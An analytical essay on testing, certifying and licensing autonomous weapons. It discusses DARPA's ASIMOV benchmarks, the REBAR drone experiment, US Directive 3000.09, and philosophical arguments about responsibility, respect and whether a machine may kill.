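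Diller and colleagues divided the five principles into 43 testable attributes, then into 121 kinds of behaviour, and then into 135 things a simulator can record. For example, a drone passes one check if it detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show the vehicle. They then tested a small drone that searched a simulated area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marked what it found. They generated 215 versions of the mission by varying the drone's direction of approach, how well the targets were hidden, how many civilians were present and how close they were.

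The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission, so a test that scored only the mission would have approved it. But the drone often marked targets close to civilian bystanders when it should have held back, even in versions that the system rated as easy. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

The drone acted on a target only once it had enough confidence in the identification, views from several angles and a consistent label from frame to frame. These conditions test only whether the target is what it seems to be, not who is standing next to it. The experiment therefore shows that REBAR can expose a missing safeguard. It leaves open the harder question of whether REBAR could expose a safeguard that works badly, such as one that overlooks people lying down.

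There is also little evidence for any single level of difficulty. The 215 versions fell into 12 levels, an average of about 18 per level, and a weapon that passed 18 out of 18 independent cases could still have a failure rate of about 15 per cent.

### How a failure can raise the score

REBAR can give a hard scene a low difficulty rating, because it looks up each condition in a table and uses the lowest rating. In one example, light rain rates 20 out of 100, and the fog, the drone's height and the position of the sun all rate higher, so the scene rates 20. The method is cautious when a drone succeeds, because the drone earns credit only for the easiest condition. But a scene with no rain and very thick fog gets the lowest possible rating, even though a drone might fail there because it could see nothing.

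Much of this "ethical difficulty" is difficulty in seeing the target. Rain obscures a radar truck without making it harder to decide whether destroying the truck would justify killing nearby civilians. The number of civilians and their distance from the target are closer to what DARPA wanted to measure.

REBAR then combines the checks by ignoring those the drone failed and giving the drone the lowest difficulty among those it passed. It separately reports the share of checks passed as "confidence". The table follows Diller and colleagues' example, in which three checks have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80.

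| | Difficulty 30 | Difficulty 50 | Difficulty 80 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Second run | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

The drone did worse in the second run but got a higher score. Its average was 40, and would have been 30 if it had passed every check in both runs. Diller and colleagues accept this because the failure also lowers its confidence score. That is reasonable as long as everyone reads both numbers, but a procurement officer who sees "ARL 40" beside "ARL 30" in a summary will naturally pick the worse drone. "Confidence" is also an unfortunate name for a success rate. A drone that passes every check in a single run has a confidence of 100 per cent, although one run is very little evidence of how it will do in the next thousand.

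These numbers depend on people's judgements, such as that light rain rates 20 and that half the camera frames is enough. Diller and colleagues let the user adjust the tables, which makes the system flexible, but an army could then raise a weapon's score without changing the weapon. If light rain rated 40, the scene in the example would too, provided the other conditions rated at least that high. An independent body should therefore fix the tables before the test, for the same reason that medical regulators make researchers fix the margin before a trial.

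Diller and colleagues also acknowledge that dividing up the principles takes experts a lot of work. A simulation can't test whether the hardware's kill switch is reliable or how well the weapon resists physical tampering, so REBAR would have to be part of a larger set of tests.

### Zero for illegal, one for lawful

Ronald Arkin, whose comparison with human soldiers inspired the Arkin test, has worked on a different scoring scheme with DARPA funding. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues start with the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove that directly, so they divide it into claims that the weapon follows each of the five principles, then divide those further until testers can prove each claim from evidence. Engineers use similar structures, called assurance cases, to argue that a complicated system is safe.

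For the sentry, one branch might run from "it uses force responsibly" to "it spares people who surrender" to "it detects raised hands at 100 metres at dusk". A tester can check the last claim. But proving all the lowest-level claims proves the top one only if the list is complete. If nobody included people who surrender by lying face down, the sentry could pass every test and still shoot them.

The weapon then gets a number for each principle, and sometimes a letter. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal. One means minimal legal compliance, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that baseline. The letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires:

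- A is for double intention, the principle that an attacker should actively try to reduce harm to civilians and accept some cost in doing so. The name comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought it wasn't enough merely not to intend the harm.
- B is for enhancing honour, as when a weapon chooses a more honourable way of attacking or abandons a lawful but dishonourable attack.
- C is for assurance about *jus ad bellum*, the question of whether the war itself is just.
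- D is for helping soldiers with difficult choices, such as what to do about an armed child whom the law might allow them to shoot.

So a sentry with "1A" for responsibility would meet the legal minimum and also go out of its way to spare civilians. Separating the law from wider ethics is a clear advantage over a moral Turing test, in which a panel gives a single verdict on both. A letter for honour also can't offset an illegal use, because the zero for illegality remains visible.

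Level 1 still depends on human judgement, because a military lawyer defines the baseline. The lawyer's reading of the law will also affect the letters. A lawyer who reads the duty to take precautions strictly will include much of double intention in level 1, while a more permissive lawyer will count it towards an A. Under the permissive lawyer, a sentry that takes this extra care could be rated "1A" and one that doesn't could be rated "1". Under the strict lawyer, the same two sentries could be rated "1" and "0".

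The higher numbers are harder to interpret, because Arkin and colleagues don't say what a percentage improvement on minimal legal compliance would measure. If it means fewer civilian deaths in the same scenarios, testers can measure it. But a weapon can't be 20 per cent more lawful than one that scores 1, because a score of 1 already requires never breaking the law.

Testers would reach a score by combining the mission's difficulty, evidence about the weapon's design, and its behaviour in many simulated versions of the mission. The proposal uses the convoy beside the hospital as its worked example, but describes the scheme as initial and gives no scores for it.

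Another approach is to automate the weighing of ethical considerations. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a way for an autonomous system to derive the weights. In its example, the weapon already has reliable scores for proportionality and for protecting its own side, but getting a reliable score for proportionality is most of the problem.

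### Asaro's doubts, and DARPA's

The New Republic reported that DARPA's budget request allotted $5 million to ASIMOV in 2024 and $22 million in 2025. The magazine asked Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whether he worried that contractors might decide the ethical terms for their own weapons. "I mean, they do anyway," he said. The concern is fair, since two of Arkin's co-authors work for Lockheed Martin. DARPA's plan includes a government team to check the contractors' benchmarks and an advisory group on ethics and law. These would protect against a contractor writing itself an easy test if both groups could reject a benchmark as well as comment on it.

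More fundamentally, Asaro doubts that ethics can be measured. A machine can practise a task billions of times, he said, but "Ethics doesn't quite work that way. It isn't quantitative." People develop moral character over a lifetime, partly by learning from bad decisions.

Asaro's objection to calling a weapon ethical seems right. No readiness level could show that a drone had a character, and DARPA's language about ethical ability makes it easy to think otherwise. The objection is weaker against measuring conduct, since an army needs no theory of character to count how often a sentry shoots people who have surrendered. It has most force where the benchmark combines unlike things into one score. A level 6 for "responsible" might combine good treatment of prisoners with poor care for bystanders, and ethics gives no way to determine how much of one makes up for how much of the other.

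When DARPA announced the ASIMOV contracts, the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at the agency, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. On that view, even a clear negative result from ASIMOV would be useful. The danger is that people will keep using the scores after they have forgotten the doubts, and that a commander five years later will know a drone only as "level 7".

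### What official review requires

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has argued that the rules for autonomous weapons should require "meaningful human certification" rather than the "meaningful human control" over each use that many states and campaigners want. She thinks a person who has seconds to approve a strike may add little, so people should exercise their judgement earlier, by deciding which targets are legitimate and requiring rigorous tests to show that the weapon performs better than a human would. Her proposal has the same difficulties as Arkin's comparison with soldiers, including which humans to compare the weapon with. It also makes the quality of the tests more important, because nobody would be reviewing each strike for problems the tests missed.

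Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe a method. A state could submit the results of a moral Turing test as evidence, but passing the test wouldn't show that using the weapon is lawful, because a machine can be indistinguishable from soldiers who break the law.

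The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it has its own procedure. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must establish "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for instructions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The department's general counsel coordinates the legal review.

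The directive exempts some defensive weapons from the senior approvals if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects. The Phalanx gun qualifies when it shoots down missiles, but the sentry would need all the approvals because it shoots people. It would need them again if its software, its surroundings or the enemy's tactics changed substantially. This is a sensible way to handle refugees camping outside a certified sentry's fence, or an enemy learning to defeat it with wet tarpaulins, as long as somebody notices in time. The directive gives no maximum failure rate, but it requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

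The US directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human to approve each attack. It covers weapons that need no operator once activated, and sets out how to get them approved. A defence official nonetheless told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent.

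Outsiders have little chance to see how well the Defense Department's review procedure works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That set a deadline in early September, so the details above may change. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would limit the dangers of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). CSIS wants a broader definition of an autonomous weapon that covers the software that combines sensor data and selects targets,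 as well as the drone that fires. This is a good idea for testing, because if the software chooses the target and a separate drone attacks it, even a faultless test of the drone would not evaluate the software's choice.

Congress may write some of the procedure into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would codify the 2023 reviews, require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and set up a register of failures and near misses. After a weapon enters service, such records would serve some of the same purposes as DARPA's test ports. The bill would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work as expected, though the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. In June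 it was still uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill, and the House version was less specific.

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the United Nations group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The November talks, however, ended only in an agreement to hold more talks. A definition settles which weapons any future rules would cover, but not what would have to be shown about those weapons or who would check.

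Neither Article 36 nor the American directive requires a moral Turing test, and the UN talks have not made one a condition for using a weapon. ASIMOV doesn't use one either, since its benchmarks compare a weapon's conduct with stated principles and thresholds rather than with a human's conduct.

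## Could any pass make it permissible to let a machine kill?

Suppose testers had solved all these problems. A perfect test predicts how the robot sentry will behave at the fence, and the sentry passes. It will wrongly shoot 20 of the next 10,000 harmless people who approach. The army's best alternative is a soldier who fires only if an advisory machine also recommends it, and this arrangement would wrongly shoot 50 of the same 10,000. The sentry is also at least as good at stopping attackers. These figures are invented and generous to the sentry, but they leave only the last step of the certification argument in dispute, which is whether a morally competent machine may kill without a further human decision.

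### The lives that refusal would cost

If the army refuses to use the sentry, 30 more people die for every 10,000 who approach. They are farmers and lost drivers, and they seem to gain nothing from a soldier having approved the shot. Arkin's case for autonomous weapons relies on this kind of comparison, which doesn't require the machine to be perfect.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, suggests that this may be the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. We expect him to kill none, because he could always have refrained. But a commander who has to guard a base must post someone, and he knows that the soldiers he posts will make mistakes and shoot some harmless people. Requiring guards to be perfect would rule out human soldiers as well as machines.

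Counting deaths also ignores who bears the risk. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons but accept that a lower death toll isn't enough to justify them. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another reduces deaths to 11, but does so by making one million people five times more likely to die than before. Most people would object to the second policy on behalf of that million, even though it saves more lives.

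Simpson and Müller argue that a good autonomous weapon is more like a third policy, which removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. Such a weapon removes the risk to the army's own soldiers and lowers it for civilians near the fighting, so the benefits are unequal but nobody is worse off. They compare the weapon to a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam might collapse, which is a new danger, but the villagers are still less likely to drown. They require that the weapon expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows.

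The sentry could have the better total and still fail the first condition. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people carry spades, and all 20 of the sentry's victims come from that group. The soldier and the advisory machine would have shot about five people with spades and 45 others. The sentry saves the 45 but makes people with spades four times as likely to die. A perfect test would have to report the risk to each group separately, and an army that saw this should fix the fault before using the sentry.

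Could civilians make the machine permissible by consenting to it? Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's far more destructive operations. He answers that such consent is coerced, since the offer amounts to "accept our robots or we will send our soldiers". He is right that a preference of this kind can't justify the war, or the fence. But an army entitled to guard the fence still owes the people outside it the least dangerous guard it can provide, whether or not anyone asks them what they prefer.

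### Acting for the right reasons

Armies don't ask for proof of good motives before they send soldiers to fight. A recruit may enlist for the pay or to avenge a brother, and his sergeant has only a rough idea of what the recruit will be thinking when he fires. If good conduct is enough for a soldier, it seems odd to demand more from a machine that behaves better.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that even if machines made moral decisions as well as people do, deploying them would be wrong, because a machine can't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. On the most plausible accounts, acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. James Simpson, who summarises this argument in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), thinks it unsound. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems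 and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins trace the concern with a soldier's motives back at least to Augustine.

Suppose a guard enjoys killing, and the rules at the fence allow enough of it to satisfy him. He follows them exactly. Most people would want him removed even if he had the best record in the unit. This is partly because they expect him to break the rules once they stop suiting him, and a perfect test would remove that worry. Any remaining unease supports the argument from right reasons.

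But the sentry doesn't enjoy killing either. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom had made the original argument, concede that the argument "cuts both ways", since a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones. Young (2022) builds on this in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, arguing that a weapon incapable of acting for a bad reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for a good one. Judged on motives alone, only an ideal soldier would be better than the machine, and Young thinks the lives a machine could save might outweigh even that advantage.

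Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects the argument. As Skerker and colleagues report his view, the machine carries out conditional orders that people programmed in advance and makes no decision of its own, so those people's reasons are the ones to examine. This account fits a sentry with written rules better than one that learned from examples, because nobody wrote the rule that the second sentry follows.

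Robillard also describes the conclusion of Purves and his colleagues as *pro tanto*, meaning that the machine's lack of reasons counts against using it but can be outweighed. If so, a difference of 30 lives in every 10,000 might well outweigh it. The argument would then give an army a reason to prefer a good soldier over a machine that would do equally well, which falls far short of supporting a ban.

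### A contract that a machine cannot join

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later moved the argument from the motives a soldier has to the capacities he needs. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides may attack one another whichever side has the better cause. They explain it as a kind of contract:

1. A soldier who enlists gives up his claim that enemy soldiers must not attack him, as long as they follow the rules of war. They give up the same claim against him.
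2. People can give up such a claim only to someone who can bear duties in return, and that takes an understanding of why a human life matters.
3. A machine has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die, so it can't have this understanding. The soldier has given up nothing to it.
4. An officer can't hand his own permission to the machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm.

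If the argument works, it applies even to a sentry that never makes a mistake. Skerker and colleagues write that "All AWS targets are illegitimate targets", where AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems. The 30 lives concerned harmless people, but this objection is made on behalf of the attackers. On this view, a sentry that shoots 970 soldiers storming the base violates the rights of all 970, and each violation counts as a success on the test.

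One reply is a dilemma. If the sentry is a simple device, the officer who switches it on does the killing, as he would with a rifle, so he hasn't handed the task to anyone. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers can give up their claims to it. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple devices but dispute the one about sophisticated machines. They argue that people break the rules of war for several reasons, many unrelated to moral understanding. A soldier may mistake a camera for a gun, or react a moment too late. A machine could obey the rules better than soldiers do just by making fewer such mistakes, without understanding why the rules matter.

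That answer is convincing, but it leaves the contract argument with an awkward result. The objection doesn't apply to a mine that kills whoever steps on it, because the mine is too simple to count as an agent, but it does apply to a sentry that can recognise a surrender. So an engineer who taught the mine to spare the wounded would at some point turn a permissible way of killing enemy soldiers into a violation of their rights. Mines are objectionable for other reasons, but it is strange that this improvement should count against one.

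The argument also depends on how an attacker loses his protection. On the contract view, he gives up his claim not to be killed by particular people. Simpson and Müller describe a rival view, on which someone forfeits the right not to be killed by posing an unjust threat, much as a murderer does in civilian life. If a man driving a truck bomb at sleeping soldiers has forfeited that right, it isn't obvious that he can object to being stopped by a machine. Skerker and colleagues leave open whether their objection outweighs the good that autonomous weapons might do. They offer it mainly to explain why many people find killing by robots grotesque, and one of the three admits that he doesn't find death by robot worse than death by terrorist.

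Sparrow's objection from respect has a similar source. He draws on Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, whatever we do to a person must be aimed at him as a person. When a machine picks the target, Sparrow writes, there is in a sense "no one who decides whether the target of the attack should live or die". He admits that the objection is strongest if the robot does the killing. If a commander kills by means of the robot, the insult depends largely on what people conventionally take such a death to express. He still thinks that kind of insult is enough to support a ban.

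Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change. Few people now think artillery is more disrespectful than a bayonet, and shoppers soon got used to self-checkout machines. The self-checkout comparison is weak, because shoppers could usually queue for a cashier instead. People can also get used to something that is still an insult. But an objection based on convention has to be checked against what people feel, including the people the weapons might be used against.

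### Someone to answer for the dead

The sentry in this example will still shoot 20 harmless people. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier had done it, such as bombing a column of troops who have clearly surrendered. He considered the designers, the commander and the machine. The designers built the weapon to learn from experience, so they could not foresee what it would do. The commander ordered the mission but not the atrocity. Nobody can punish the machine. If we insist on blaming commanders, they are "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control", in a passage that Danaher (2017) quotes in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*.

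Gerdes also wanted someone to be accountable for the deaths, out of respect for the dignity of those killed. A certificate records that the sentry met a standard on a certain date. It doesn't provide an accountable person, and a farmer's widow can't question it.

Sparrow's objection applies even to a flawless weapon that commits no crimes, because his principle covers lawful killings too. He holds that nobody may wage war unless someone can justly bear responsibility for the enemy soldiers who die in it, and perfect accuracy would not make anyone responsible for those deaths.

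The best reply is that the people who send the weapon are responsible for what it does. Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle may not be fully responsible for the people he shoots, but the adults who armed him are responsible, so there is no responsibility gap. A commander also can't say he had no control over the sentry if he chose the fence, the hours and the rules, and had a test result that predicted 20 deaths. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly argues that these machines can only malfunction, not commit war crimes, because they get their goals from us.

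Simpson and Müller divide the responsibility the way we divide it for a bridge. A public authority decides how reliable the bridge must be, the engineer builds it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses under a seven-ton truck when the limit was five tons, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the concrete had too much sand, the engineer is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a bridge that was properly built and used, nobody is to blame. Likewise, if the authority was right to accept a rate of 2 in 1,000, and everyone else did their job, nobody is to blame for the sentry's 20 victims.

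This answers Sparrow but may not satisfy Gerdes. Unlike a flood, the army has a commander, and it chose to put a gun at the fence knowing roughly how many harmless people it would kill. Even if that was the best choice available, the army owes their families compensation and an explanation, which somebody has to give in person. Simpson and Müller accept something close to this for drugs, where a company may owe compensation for a rare side effect even though it was right to sell the drug. An army can arrange for someone to be answerable for the deaths even where no one is to blame.

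Seumas Miller (2025) describes how an army might assign responsibility for a killing. In his example, a soldier on the ground reports a man digging, and a drone crew studies video of him and concludes that he is planting a bomb. The commander gives the order and the operator fires. They all share responsibility for the death, and each is responsible for his own part in it. Miller argues that armies can close apparent gaps in responsibility by redesigning roles so that a particular person has a duty to check the target beforehand and must account for any mistake afterwards. He would make some units criminally liable as a whole for the worst outcomes, with heavier penalties for commanders.

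Yet Miller rejects weapons that nobody can override once they are active. He would allow some that a supervisor can override, ideally where the supervisor has the time and information to judge each attack. He also considers two harder cases, a mass attack too fast for anyone to judge shot by shot, and a single attacker who will kill a great many civilians unless a machine reacts at once. A sentry that fires within four seconds at one man with a rifle fits none of these cases, because the supervisor has too little time, the man is alone, and the people in danger are soldiers. Someone can therefore accept Miller's whole account of shared responsibility and still oppose licensing the sentry to guard alone.

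Punishing the machine itself would be another way to fill the gap. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that military robots will certainly make some mistakes, and argues that they should be able to respond properly when people blame them. That might help engineers correct the sentry, but it would do little for the widow unless the machine could understand what it had done.

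### A machine that could refuse

A machine that did understand would avoid most of these objections. It could act for the right reasons, join the contract between combatants and answer for its mistakes. But it would then be a full moral agent, which Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, presents as one side of a dilemma. Machines that lack capacities like ours can't make moral judgements as we do, and nobody can properly hold them responsible, so they shouldn't decide whom to kill. Machines that have those capacities would be beings like us, and it would be cruel to create them only to send them out to kill and die.

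According to Simpson and Müller, Sparrow had argued that once a machine's life has moral value, sending it to war in place of a soldier saves nothing. Suppose the enemy destroys 40 sentries in the time it takes 10,000 harmless people to approach the fence. If the sentries are equipment, the army has saved 30 lives and lost some money. If they are persons, it has also lost 40 lives, though the loss might be smaller if engineers could restore a destroyed sentry from a copy.

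Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and some people believe they should refuse to fight in an unjust war at all. An agent of this kind, which could judge a killing wrong and act on that judgement, might also refuse for the same reasons. It would be a conscript if the army overrode its refusal and a recruit if the army respected it, so a certificate for equipment would not be appropriate in either case.

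Zárdai objects to building such agents for war. This objection has less force against a machine that was built for another purpose and later chose to enlist. But if its makers had trained it to want to enlist, its consent would count for about as much as that of a child raised to be a soldier. Zárdai also assumes that a machine with all our other moral capacities would be conscious. Someone who rejects that assumption could imagine a responsible agent that has no experiences and so cannot be hurt. It is hard to say what it would mean to punish such an agent, or why a victim's family should care about its remorse.

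The dilemma doesn't rule out a machine that is competent but isn't an agent, which is the kind a certificate is meant for. Using such a machine as a weapon wouldn't wrong it. But people have to answer for what it does, because the machine can't be held responsible.

### A narrower licence

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) argues that people who want to ban these weapons must meet a substantial burden of proof, because they are asking governments to give up a potentially transformative technology. It calls for narrower, more specific criticisms. A government that wants to use a new weapon also has a burden, because it must first check that the weapon is lawful. Both sides could argue more concretely if the question were whether to license one weapon for one job.

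No test is perfect, so a licence has to limit the damage a weapon can do if the test wrongly passed it. The table gives invented licence terms for two weapons, a drone that hunts tanks and the sentry.

| Term | Drone that attacks tanks | Sentry that shoots people |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | One model and software version, which can't learn during a mission | The same |
| Target | Moving tanks and self-propelled guns | Armed attackers who have not surrendered |
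| Area | 20 km of border that civilians have left | 300 m of fence beside a farm road |
| Certifier | A named official outside the manufacturer and the unit | The same |
| Expiry | 90 days, or when civilians return | 30 days, or when the farming season changes |
| Withdrawal | After an attack on anything else, or on a crew that has surrendered | After any shooting of a harmless person |

The limits on target and area make it more likely that the weapon reduces the risk to civilians. Simpson and Müller expected weapons would soon be able to tell armoured vehicles from ordinary trucks by their heat and shape, and suggested using such weapons to stop Russian armour from crossing into eastern Ukraine. Sparrow, too, thinks a weapon confined to a carefully drawn "kill box" might rarely attack the wrong things, but warns that it would still struggle to recognise a crew too badly wounded to fight.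 The ban on learning follows Miller, who thinks an unpredictable system may be acceptable if it can't change during a mission, carries a small charge and operates far from civilians.

The licence should also name the unit that will use the weapon. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that it makes little sense to call a system reliable or unreliable without specifying its use, and that reliability also depends on the user. A crew that has trained with the drone for a year may notice that it is mistaking wrecks for working tanks, when a crew that received it last week may not.

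A named certifier partly meets Sparrow's and Gerdes's demand. She answers for the finding that the drone met the standard, and the commander answers for the decision to use it there. He must not be able to use her signature as an excuse, as he could under the British safe-harbour rule that Kenneth Anderson criticised. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* proposes that states file their certificates with the United Nations, the Red Cross or another international body. States would still do the certifying themselves, and manufacturers would demonstrate their weapons in realistic trials because they won't share their designs. Outsiders would at least know whom to ask about a certificate, but filing wouldn't stop a government from certifying its own bad weapon.

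The army can easily promise to withdraw the drone after a mistake, because mistakes should be rare in an empty border zone, but that promise is much harder to make for the sentry. If 10,000 harmless people approach in a year, even the excellent sentry in this example shoots one of them about every 18 days, and each death suspends the licence. The soldier and the advisory machine then take over, and they shoot a harmless person about once a week. The army could instead withdraw the sentry only when it does worse than the test predicted. That would save lives, but an officer would have to tell a family that the sentry was still in use after killing their son because the test had predicted about that many deaths.

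On these terms, several of the objections don't apply to the drone. It is far from being an agent, so nobody wrongs it by using it, and its commander can't plausibly say that the drone chose the battle. Skerker and colleagues accept that sufficiently simple weapons are only a soldier's tools, and a machine that matches the shapes of tanks inside a box the soldier drew is arguably one of them. The sentry is much closer to the weapons they had in mind, because it judges whether a person is attacking or surrendering.

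A pass isn't enough to make it permissible to let the sentry kill. The argument that it would save lives is serious, and a machine's lack of motives doesn't defeat it. But the army would also need people who answer for each death, a fair distribution of the remaining risk, and evidence that no system in which a human decides would do as well. Even then, the licence wouldn't satisfy Miller, who wants a supervisor with time to intervene, or anyone who agrees with Sparrow that a person should decide whether another person dies.

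A narrow licence also cannot address objections to autonomous weapons as a class. Simpson and Müller, who want governments to regulate these weapons rather than ban them, admit that a force which risks none of its own soldiers may make it too easy to go to war. An official reviewing a licence for 20 kilometres of border has no reason to consider that risk. Yet an army could cover a whole front with 50 such licences, each reasonable on its own.
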